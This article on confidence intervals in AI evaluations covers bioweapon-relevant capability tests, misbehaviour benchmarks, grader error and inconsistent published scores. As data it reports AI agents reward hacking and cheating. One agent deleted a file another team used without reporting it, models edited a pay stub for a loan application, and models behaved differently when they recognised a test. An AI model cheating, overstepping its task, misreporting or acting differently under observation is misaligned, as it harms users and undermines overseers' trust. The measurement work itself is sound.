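Whether o3 appears better at troubleshooting than the older o1 depends on which version of the Virology Capabilities Test is used. OpenAI's 2025 report gave both models a score of 59% on a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, recommends a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct statement and no incorrect ones. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

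Random guessing succeeds less often in the harder format. With five statements, a model that guesses at random has a 20% chance of picking a single correct answer, but only a 3% chance of picking the correct set from the 31 possible ones.

The test has 322 questions, according to OpenAI's 2026 report. With the formula for independent tests, the standard error of the 9-point gap is:

√( 0.44 × 0.56 / 322 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 322 ) = 3.8 points

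The 95% interval for the gain is 1.5 to 16.5 points. A paired interval would be more appropriate because both models answered the same questions. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, it would run from 3.7 to 14.3 points. The paired interval would include zero only if the models had fewer than about 17 correct answers in common, and even unrelated models with these scores would share about 50. The gain is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions.

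The gain also matters for the safety decision. In 2026, OpenAI's threshold for the harder version was 31%, an estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. The Wilson interval for o1's 35% runs from 30.0% to 40.4%, which includes the threshold. The interval for o3's 44% runs from 38.7% to 49.5%, entirely above the threshold.

A confidence interval in the original report would not have revealed any of this. Assuming about the same number of questions, each score of 59% has an interval from 53.6% to 64.2%, whatever the answer format. The paired interval for the gap of zero, again assuming a correlation of 0.5, is −5.4 to 5.4 points. A reader would have concluded that a 9-point gain was unlikely and been more confident that o3 had not improved, which is sound for the single-answer version but wrong for the harder one.

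OpenAI did not hide anything. It had stated the answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated, meaning that better models could no longer score much higher. A ceiling as low as about 59% could be possible, since McCaslin and colleagues cite work in which scores on several biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, possibly because of errors in the questions.

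The change of format may not fully explain the difference. OpenAI had used an early, slightly different set of questions, and a different organisation ran the later tests. Chance could also contribute, because the difference between two gains has a wider margin of error than a single gain. The gains of 0 and 9 points differ by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points if the correlation within each pair of scores is 0.5, and about 11 if it is zero.

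Human baselines raise the same problem. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results to show how much a baseline helps. They note that the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one, so the comparison favours the model.

### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI had adopted SecureBio's preferred scoring. Its report on GPT-6 Astra gives the number of questions, the answer format, the expert baseline and a threshold for each of the four tests for High capability, a clear improvement on the o3 report. But neither the written results nor the figure captions for these tests give an interval or the number of runs, so they do not meet even STREAM's minimum for uncertainty. OpenAI does label 95% intervals elsewhere in the report, for instance in its results on jailbreaks and hidden underperformance.

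Readers can calculate approximate intervals from the question counts. Those in the table use the Wilson formula and treat each score as the result of one run on independent questions. Because the model refuses some questions, OpenAI reports a second score that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score (95% interval) | With refusals as successes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
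| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% (50.3 to 61.1) | 63.1% (57.7 to 68.2) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% (32.5 to 50.8) | 45.4% (36.3 to 54.8) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% (50.7 to 74.4) | 90.0% (79.9 to 95.3) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% (40.7 to 56.2) | 63.5% (55.7 to 70.6) |

OpenAI concludes that Astra is above the threshold on three of the four tests, but the intervals in the last column support that for only two. On the third, the 60-question test, the interval just reaches down to the threshold. ProtocolQA is the only test that appears to indicate a lower risk, but its interval extends just above the threshold, so the result does not rule out the capability. The uncertainty did not affect the outcome, because OpenAI treated the model as High anyway.

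How refusals are scored matters more than chance on the 60-question test, changing the score by 27 points. Counting refusals as successes gives a cautious upper bound, but other testers use different rules. SecureBio excluded refused questions and reported 57.8% for a pre-release version of Astra on the virology test. Applying that rule to OpenAI's figures gives about 60%.

The rebuilt intervals are approximate. A score of 55.78% on 322 questions corresponds to 179.6 correct answers, so it must be an average over several runs. The true interval is therefore probably a little narrower. TroubleshootingBench has three questions about each of 52 protocols, which makes its interval too narrow. If the correlation between questions about the same protocol were above roughly 0.7, the interval around the unadjusted score would include the threshold.

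The thresholds are estimates too. The 31% comes from a group of 36 virologists, in which the one at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. For a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the 80th percentile runs from the 24th-lowest score to the 34th-lowest. STREAM gives full credit only if a report also includes a measure of uncertainty for the human results.

Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four current tests. It came closest on a test of predicting how well 1,100 variants of a harmless virus shell assemble, where its rank correlation was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. A standard approximation gives a confidence interval of about 0.48 to 0.57, so chance in the choice of variants would not explain the shortfall if the variants are independent. OpenAI calls the 0.600 threshold preliminary and based it on advice from internal and external experts.

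### Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has improved its reporting of intervals further. Its 2025 report gave no labelled interval for the virology test, while the 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1 labels the error bars as bootstrap 95% intervals around the mean of all trials, which meets STREAM's minimum. The text and caption do not state the number of trials, which STREAM requires for full credit, or whether the bootstrap resampled questions, trials or both.

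For two tests of biological sequence design and prediction, by contrast, Anthropic states that each model made eight attempts and plots the individual results, but it gives the spread of those attempts instead of a confidence interval. Neither company's report gives both an interval and the number of runs in the text and captions for any one biology test.

The missing number of trials affects how readers can interpret a change in the virology test. Anthropic updated its implementation of the test to support newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59. Opus 5 went from 3 points ahead to 4 points behind. If the questions stayed the same, only variation between runs or the update can explain this 7-point swing.

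Suppose the test has 322 questions and two fifths of the variance in single answers lies between runs. The margin for the swing would then be about 7 points if each score came from one run, and about 3 points if each averaged five. Chance could explain the swing with one run per score, but with five, the update would clearly have changed the ranking. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful for CB-1 capabilities, which is reasonable because every score is far above its benchmark of 0.221, the experts' average. OpenAI's threshold for the same test is 9 points higher, so the two companies could have drawn different conclusions from a score of 25%.

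A closer result came from two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Neither the text nor the caption gives an interval, and readers cannot calculate one because these are graded scores from an unstated number of attempts. Chance alone could easily have put the 0.81 above or below the threshold. As with Astra, the decision did not depend on this result, since Anthropic already treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities.

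### Where the close decisions are now

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, and the company again treated its new models as High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi noted that scores on the High-level biology tests had "regressed slightly". SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological capabilities. Small declines are weak evidence that a model has become less capable. On a test with 60 questions and scores around 63%, a change of up to about 12 points could be due to chance, even if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5.

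Some of the newer tests are smaller still. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If OpenAI scored the answers as right or wrong, the margin of error around a score of 50% would be about 21 percentage points, and larger if results from the same academic are related. OpenAI calls this test exploratory, which is appropriate for such a small sample.

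Recent models already receive the safeguards for the lower threshold, so the open question is usually whether they have reached the higher one. The outside reviewers at MCNAIR note that Anthropic's assessment now concentrates on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 but extended some safeguards beyond those it applied to Opus 5.

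Anthropic regards automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for that decision and relies heavily on experts who try to plan an attack with the model's help, then rate its contribution from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a 3, and a third gave it a 0. The average is 2, but a conventional 95% interval from these three ratings would be wider than the whole scale. The experts' written reasons are therefore more informative than their average score. They reported that the model rarely produced new ideas and that it made mistakes only a specialist would catch.

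## Misbehaviour rates: rare events and few scenarios

Biology tests measure what a model can do. Developers and outside testers also measure how often a model does something it shouldn't, such as cheating on a task, misleading a user or helping with fraud. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when a developer calls a model "safer than its predecessor", the claim means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

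A misbehaviour rate is a share of runs, so the formulas for accuracy apply. But good models rarely misbehave, so a published rate may be based on only a few incidents. Testers also tend to have few distinct situations where a model could misbehave, so they run each one many times.

### What Gray Swan counted

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on 17 safety benchmarks, in December 2026. One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

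Among the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal writes that Astra cheated in 0.8% "of scenarios", but 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario. The share of runs and the share of scenarios can differ widely, since a model that cheats in one run out of 20 in every scenario cheats in 5% of runs and 100% of scenarios.

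Gray Swan's overview gives the rates without run counts or intervals. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and the testers repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but he doesn't say how many variants there were. If each scenario had one variant, each model would have had 125 runs, and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. Astra's score would then represent one instance of cheating. Fable's 4.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, so unless some runs are missing, some scenarios had more than one variant.

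Faisal does give one interval, 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate is also 4.1%.

### Why 500 runs can be worth 75

Suppose a tester runs a model 20 times in each of 25 scenarios, and it cheats in 4% of the 500 runs. If the runs are independent, the margin of error is 1.7 percentage points. Independence is a generous assumption, because all the runs in a scenario share the same loophole, and a model that exploits it once will often do so again. With an assumed correlation of 0.3 between results in the same scenario, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the margin grows to 4.4 points.

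The 500 runs then provide as much information as about 75 independent ones. A margin of 4.4 points around 4% reaches below zero, so the Wilson formula is a better choice here. With 75 runs, it gives an interval of 1.4% to 11.1%.

The tester could get a narrower interval from the same number of runs by spreading them over more scenarios. In the table, the rate stays at 4% and the correlation at 0.3.

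| Scenarios | Runs in each | Equivalent independent runs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 75 | 4.4 points |
| 50 | 10 | 135 | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 5 | 227 | 2.5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.7 points |

Repeating the original 25 scenarios more times would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent runs could not exceed 83 (25 divided by 0.3) however many repeats the tester added.

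The interval for Opus 5.5 is consistent with this. If it is a 95% interval, its width implies a standard error of about 1.7 points, the same as for 140 independent runs. If the interval also accounts for the choice of scenarios, the model's cheating rates in the 25 scenarios must have a standard deviation of about 8 points around the 4.1% average. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in five scenarios, and never in the other 20, would produce nearly that spread. The interval may still be too narrow, since there are only 11 environments and scenarios in the same environment could share loopholes.

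The variation between these 25 scenarios matters only if the concern extends beyond them, as Gray Swan's does. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company as saying that agents meet such chances "many times a day in ordinary work", so the rate to aim for is very close to zero. In 1,000 similar situations, a rate of 0.8% would mean eight dishonest actions and 4.1% would mean 41. Whether the rates carry over to ordinary work depends on how well the 25 scenarios represent it.

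### Which gaps are firmly established

Only one of the models has an interval, so comparing the others requires some assumptions. If every rate is as precise as one from 140 independent runs, as the rate for Opus 5.5 appears to be, the standard errors are 0.8 percentage points for Astra, 1.7 for Fable and 2.3 for Neon. The models' results are probably correlated because they all faced the same scenarios, so the table shows the 95% intervals with and without a correlation of 0.5.

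| Gap | Size | Interval if uncorrelated | Interval if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Fable | 3.3 points | −0.3 to 6.9 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| Fable and Neon | 3.9 points | −1.7 to 9.5 | −0.1 to 7.9 |
| Astra and Neon | 7.2 points | 2.5 to 11.9 | 3.2 to 11.2 |

Of these three gaps, only the one between Astra and Neon is firmly established. Astra probably cheats less than Fable, but the interval for that gap excludes zero only if the correlation is above about 0.2. The order of Fable and Neon is uncertain. Faisal says Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment for free, so a reader could replace the assumed correlation with a measured one, at least across the 11 environments.

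The larger differences in the tracker are much more reliable. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, 10 points more than its successor Opus 5.5, and the interval for that gap is 3.3 to 16.7 points even if runs are uncorrelated. Grok 4.7's rate is 46.8 points above Fable's. If all runs in a scenario had the same outcome, leaving effectively 25 observations per model, the interval for this gap would still be about 26 to 68 points.

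A reader who searches the ranking for surprising gaps needs a stricter standard, because twenty models form 190 pairs. Even if all the models cheated equally often, about nine or ten of those pairs would have a 95% interval for the difference that excludes zero.

### When nothing happens

Some models score zero on such tests. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with opportunities to take shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Misbehaviour rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

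A score of 0% does not mean the true rate is zero. If a model's true rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no incident in *n* independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When n runs produce no incidents, the 95% upper limit on the misbehaviour rate is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no incidents in 100 runs, the exact upper limit is 2.95%, so a model that misbehaves in 3% of runs would have about a one in twenty chance of showing none.

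This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error lies above it. A two-sided interval allows only 2.5% above its upper limit, which is therefore a little higher. For a count of zero, the upper limit of the Wilson interval simplifies to z²/(n + z²).

| Runs without an incident | Rule of three | One-sided 95% limit | Upper end of Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 27.8% |
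| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 11.4% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Clustering is especially troublesome when the count is zero, because nobody can estimate the correlation within scenarios from results that are all the same. For example, 500 clean runs in 25 scenarios fit two opposite assumptions equally well. If the runs are independent, the upper limit is 0.6%. If the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the test contains only 25 independent observations and the limit is 11%.

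The bootstrap doesn't help either. Resampling a set of zeros gives only zeros, so the interval shrinks to a point, as the Wald interval does for a perfect score. Very low rates cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose Astra's 0.8% came entirely from one scenario in which it cheated a fifth of the time. A bootstrap that redraws the 25 scenarios would miss that scenario in 36% of the samples, and the interval would run from 0% to 2.4%. The upper end would depend on that one scenario and would not account for loopholes that the other 24 happened not to contain.

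A difference between zero incidents and a few could also be due to chance. When one model has no incidents in 100 runs and another has four, the first isn't necessarily safer. If both were equally prone to misbehave, all four incidents would fall on the second model about 6% of the time.

Tests therefore need more runs as models misbehave less often. If the observed rate falls from 8% to 4%, a tester needs about 270 independent runs of each model for the confidence interval around the difference to just exclude zero. For a fall from 0.8% to 0.4%, the tester needs about 2,900 runs of each.

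### A careful report of ten identical outcomes

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?*, asked 15 models to raise the gross pay on a pay stub from $3,250 to $5,850. They worded the request in three ways and ran each wording ten times per model. The tools were simulated, and they counted a run as positive if the model issued an editing command containing the new amount.

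| Wording | Editing commands | Models with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants the change for a loan application | 21 of 149 (14.1%) | 3 of 15 |
| The user gives no reason | 49 of 148 (33.1%) | 7 of 15 |
| The user says the file was wrongly printed | 98 of 148 (66.2%) | 12 of 15 |

Many individual results were unanimous. GPT-6 Astra issued no editing command in ten trials of the loan wording, but did so in all ten trials of every other wording. Claude Fable, Claude Opus and Muse Spark issued none in 30 trials each. Ren and colleagues warn that a zero in ten trials is "an observed result, not a guarantee", because its Wilson interval reaches about 28%. Likewise, the interval for ten out of ten starts near 72%. The paper gives the count and interval for all 45 combinations of model and wording.

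Ten trials are too few to show that a model never makes the edit, but they are enough to show that Astra's behaviour changed, because the intervals for its results, 0% to 28% and 72% to 100%, are far apart. Claude Sonnet went from none in ten to one and then two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with ten trials.

Ren and colleagues also counted trials carefully. When API errors forced them to repeat a trial, they kept only one result for it so that retries would not inflate the count. Five of the 450 planned trials never produced a usable result, and the researchers excluded these from the denominator. Counting them as refusals would have made one model look slightly safer. They did not treat every missing command as a refusal, since a model may have asked a question or run out of turns.

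For the three models that never issued a command, they also give the pooled total of 0 in 30, which on its own would lower the upper limit to 11%. But they warn that pooling can hide differences between the wordings, and that a total of zero does not mean the probability is zero for other requests or documents. All the trials concern one document and one request, so even 1,000 repetitions would provide little evidence of how a model handles, for example, a forged invoice. The percentages for the three wordings describe only these 15 models. Three models issued all 21 commands under the loan wording, and Llama issued eight of them.

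Some of the edits may have been reasonable, and some of the refusals excessive. The file contained a note, visible to anyone who opened it, that it was a placeholder test document, and correcting a real printing error is legitimate.

### Errors by the automated grader

Testers with thousands of transcripts usually have another AI model decide which ones contain misbehaviour. This grader is itself a classifier, with a sensitivity (the share of real incidents it flags) and a specificity (the share of clean runs it passes). If the true rate is *r*, the observed rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

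observed rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Solving for *r* gives the correction:

r = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 4% of runs. The corrected rate is (0.04 − 0.02) / 0.88, or about 2.3%. In 1,000 runs, the grader would flag about 20 of the 23 real incidents and about 20 of the 977 clean runs, so about half of its flags would be wrong despite its high specificity.

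For rare behaviour, the corrected rate depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. In the example, changing the sensitivity to 0.8 or 1 moves the corrected rate only to 2.6% or 2.0%, whereas changing the specificity to 0.97 or 0.99 moves it to 1.1% or 3.4%.

The tester has to estimate specificity from transcripts that people have checked, so that estimate has an interval too. If the 0.98 comes from 100 clean transcripts, its Wilson interval is 93.0% to 99.4%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.9%. With 1,000 clean transcripts, the range narrows to between 1.1% and 3.0%. Neither range includes the sampling error from the runs themselves, which the correction increases by dividing the standard error by 0.88. With 500 independent runs, the margin of error rises from 1.7 to 2.0 percentage points.

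The formula can also give a negative result, which means that false alarms alone could explain every flag. With a specificity of 0.98, a model that never cheated would still score about 2%. Astra's 0.8% in the tracker therefore suggests that Gray Swan's scoring, whatever its method, has a false-alarm rate below 2%.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which models have to find a hidden code by hacking a simulated system within set rules. A language model graded each transcript, marking attempts to break the rules. The researchers checked this grader against human judgement, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and used a set of examples that people had found to estimate how many cases it missed. Every model they analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time.

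AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the grader may miss some cases. This is correct only if there are fewer false alarms than missed cases. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a true rate of 4%, the specificity would have to exceed about 99.6%. At a true rate of 30%, 95.7% would be enough, so the description is more likely to be correct for models that cheat often. The sensitivity may also be lower than the check's estimate, since examples that people noticed are probably easier to spot than the ones they overlooked.

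Grader errors may not cancel out when testers compare models, because a grader can miss more cheating in one model than in another. AISI found that models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action. If two models both cheat in 4% of runs, but the grader catches 90% of the cases for one and 60% for the other, their observed rates will be 3.6% and 2.4%. More runs would narrow the intervals around these rates and make the false difference look better established.

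### Counts and intervals in published behaviour rates

Model reports from 2026 are inconsistent in how they present uncertainty. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, labels intervals for jailbreaks and hidden underperformance but not for the main biology tests. The STREAM standard requires a measure of uncertainty only for chemical and biological tests, so a developer can follow it fully and still publish rates of lying or cheating without one. Anthropic's proposals now include reporting statistical uncertainty, checking AI graders against human experts and documenting the test configuration, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

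Refusal rates need a second measure, because a model that refuses every question about self-harm would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals but would fail people who need support. Ryan reports that Anthropic therefore advises developers to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. As with sensitivity and specificity, each rate has its own denominator, so each needs its own confidence interval.

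OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the kinds of misbehaviour that the company's GPT-6.2 reports cover, including bypassing explicit denials, misleading users about obstacles and taking destructive actions. It also discusses how a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, a source of error that no confidence interval includes. In one study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the ranking was more trustworthy than the measured rates.

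Rates from other sources often lack a usable denominator. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the testing organisation METR as finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in "~80% of attempts" on one benchmark, but does not give the number of attempts. For another benchmark, it cites two successful and 16 failed attempts by the same model to recover the answer key, but not the number of runs. It gives more detail for a third example, in which the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution, but the survey does not give the number of successful runs. Even if all 731 had succeeded, the margin of error would be 3.5 points, so the real one must be wider.

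Researchers who study hiring software omit uncertainty about as often. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, examined 28 sets of results on whether such systems treat groups of applicants fairly. Of these, 21 (75%) contained only point estimates, four included a measure of variability for every result, and three included one for some results. Only three of the 28 included confidence intervals. The sets came from 22 studies in an earlier survey, so the 75% figure may not represent the whole field.

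Wilson and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which a language model ranked equally qualified applicants with names typical of white or Black men. They measured disparate impact, which is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 counts as discriminatory, and 55.4% of the rankings fell below that threshold (95% interval 54.1% to 56.7%). When they lowered the threshold to 0.666, the point at which a difference between two groups becomes statistically significant with 50 selected candidates, the share dropped to 20.7% (19.7% to 21.8%).

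Both intervals are less than 3 points wide, but switching thresholds changes the result by 35 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers the whole range, from 19.7% to 56.7%, when nobody knows which threshold best captures real discrimination.

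## A database of 100,000 published scores: differences in test set-up

A model's score depends on the test set-up, meaning the prompts, settings, tools, limits and scoring rules that the testers chose. For example, changing the answer format of the virology test moved o3's score by 15 points. Two organisations can therefore give one model the same questions and publish different scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a database that shows how often this happens and how much testers disclose about their set-ups. In June 2026 it held 101,955 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

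### How the database matches scores

The results come from leaderboards, common testing programs and direct contributions. They enter the database in a shared format called Every Eval Ever. The researchers add benchmark descriptions, which a language model compiles from papers and web pages, and details of the models from two public catalogues.

Publishers often use different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" for one model. A matching program looks for the exact name in a table of known aliases, then tries again without capitals and punctuation, and then strips a short list of known suffixes. If it finds no match, it keeps the original name and marks it for a person to check. Each score is linked to a model, a benchmark (or part of one) and a metric, or scoring rule, such as accuracy.

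Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names of each kind by hand. The program was right for 98.3% of the model names, 86.7% of the metric names and 77.4% of the benchmark names. Merging two different benchmarks creates a false disagreement, and splitting one benchmark in two can hide a real one. If the three kinds of error were independent and equally common in every entry, about 66% of entries would be right on all three counts. The real share is probably higher, because the samples were of names rather than results, and the most frequent names are likely the easiest to match.

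### What the entries leave out

The database has 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, of which 48,698 (96.5%) lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, the only required settings are the temperature, missing from 93.9% of entries, and the maximum length of an answer, missing from 95.6%. Tests of agents also require the software that runs the agent, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's work. None of the agent entries includes the plan or the limits. The required settings don't include random seeds or hardware, so even the 3.5% of combinations with all the required settings may not have enough information for an exact repeat.

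Developers' own results are missing more of the basic test settings than outsiders' results are. The database contains both a developer's result and an outsider's for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' entries include 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries include 0.0%.

These percentages describe the database entries, which may contain less than the original publications. If a developer gives a setting in a footnote and a leaderboard copies only the score, the setting counts as missing. The figure of 0.0% means that practically no developer's entry in the comparison had either setting, perhaps partly because settings were lost in copying. But copying is not the only cause. *ReproEvalCard* (2026) audits 55 papers on systems built from language models and finds that 75% lack controls on randomness. The 96.5% may overstate how often testers leave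 out their settings, but there is little doubt that they often do.

Another headline figure is that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the 28 items of documentation that Reuel and colleagues look for. This is weak evidence about what the benchmarks' own papers contain, because it mainly reflects which benchmarks have an automatically compiled description. Only 211 of the 635 do, so the median benchmark has none. Among the benchmarks on which OpenAI's GPT-5 has results, documentation is 93% complete for those with a description and 11% complete for the others.

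### When organisations disagree

Only one source reports a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark in the database, so those scores can't be checked against a second one. The developer is the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This is unfortunate because agent tests involve more choices of tools and limits than most others.

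About 900 model-benchmark pairs have scores reported by more than one organisation. The researchers compared scores only if the metric also matched, and they found 181 groups in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark and metric. In 94 of these groups (51.9%), the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 percentage points for accuracy.

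The disagreements make up only 7.2% of all 900 or so pairs. This figure is probably so far below the 51.9% because many pairs have no metric in common. For example, the database keeps a result labelled "COT correct" (correct after written reasoning) apart from one labelled "accuracy", so it never compares them. The 7.2% in effect counts such pairs as agreements. The 51.9% leaves them out, so it is the better guide to how often comparable scores conflict, but it rests on 181 groups that were not chosen at random.

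Some conflicting scores may come from different models with the same name. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different sizes. A more convincing example of conflicting scores for a single model is GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, where the scores from three organisations range from 84.7% to 98.9%.

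### Does sampling error still matter?

Given a gap of 14 points between two scores for one model, one could object to the focus on confidence intervals. If set-ups matter this much, sampling error is the smaller problem, and readers may mistake an interval of 2 or 3 points around each score for the whole uncertainty.

MATH-500 has 500 problems, and if the organisations all used the same ones, the choice of problems cannot explain the gap. That leaves variation between runs, differences in set-up and mistakes in matching. The variance between runs is unknown, but it can't exceed p(1 − p), the total variance of a single answer. The standard error of the gap from run variation is therefore at most:

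√( 0.847 × 0.153 / 500 + 0.989 × 0.011 / 500 ) = 1.7 points

This gives a margin of 3.3 points, less than a quarter of the gap. Unless the database contains a mix-up between two versions of GPT-5, differences in test set-up must explain most of the gap, so the objection is right about cases like this one.

However, this conclusion itself required an estimate of chance, namely the interval for benchmark accuracy. The database has no such step. It applies the same 5-point threshold to every accuracy score, whatever the size of the test. Suppose two organisations each run a model once with identical set-ups. The model's accuracy is 75%, and two fifths of the variance in single answers lies between runs. Chance alone would then produce these results:

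| Questions in the test | Standard error of the gap | Probability of a gap above 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.1 points | 48% |
| 198 | 2.8 points | 8% |
| 500 | 1.7 points | 0.3% |
| 12,000 | 0.35 points | practically zero |

If all 181 groups came from tests with 198 questions, run variation would push about 15 of them over the threshold, far fewer than the 94 observed. If they all came from tests with 30 questions, about 87 would cross it. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold ignores sampling variance, but they give no breakdown by test size, so the number of false alarms is unknown. On large tests, the threshold can miss real differences. With 12,000 questions, the database would not flag a gap of 3 points, even though that is more than eight standard errors.

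The objection is also weaker when one team tests two models under the same set-up. The set-up may still suit one model better, but much of its effect cancels out. The choice of questions then matters again for any claim that extends to similar questions. On a 198-question test, a score of 75% has a margin of error of 6 points from question sampling, which is more than the gap counted as a disagreement in the database.

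Both kinds of error can go into one formula. If *S* is the standard deviation of a model's score across reasonable set-ups, the variance of a published score is:

(V + W/K) / n + S²

The first part is Miller's variance for *n* questions and *K* runs. The second does not shrink with more questions or runs, so it plays the same role as the between-study variance in a meta-analysis. Suppose *S* is 4 points and the ordinary standard error is 3 points, which combine to a total standard error of 5 points. A test with ten times as many questions would cut the ordinary standard error to 0.9 points but the total only to 4.1.

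To estimate *S*, a tester has to try several set-ups, or a reader has to find several independent reports. Readers can rarely estimate it from published scores, because 98.2% of pairs have only one reporter.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Differences between tests can affect scores more than chance does, even when researchers try hard to make the tests alike. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and for years its 50,000 test images were the standard measure of progress in image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test by following the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to select those that showed the named object, using instructions close to the original ones. They then ran existing classifiers on 10,000 of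 the new images.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on a rebuilt ImageNet test set, and by 3 to 15 on a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. Sampling error could not explain these drops, because a 95% interval for 10,000 images extends at most 1 point to either side, and a 99.99% interval at most 2. Random variation between training runs could not explain them either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a standard deviation of about 0.1 points when the same ImageNet classifier is trained repeatedly.

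The classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on both tests. PNASNet, the best on the original test, scored 82.9% on it and 72.2% on the new one, while the older ResNet-152 scored 78.3% and 67.0%. PNASNet led by about 5 points on both. But a reader who compared ResNet-152's score on the original test with PNASNet's on the new one would put the older classifier 6 points ahead. The intervals for those two scores, 77.9% to 78.7% and 71.3% to 73.1%, are far apart, so the wrong conclusion would appear well supported.

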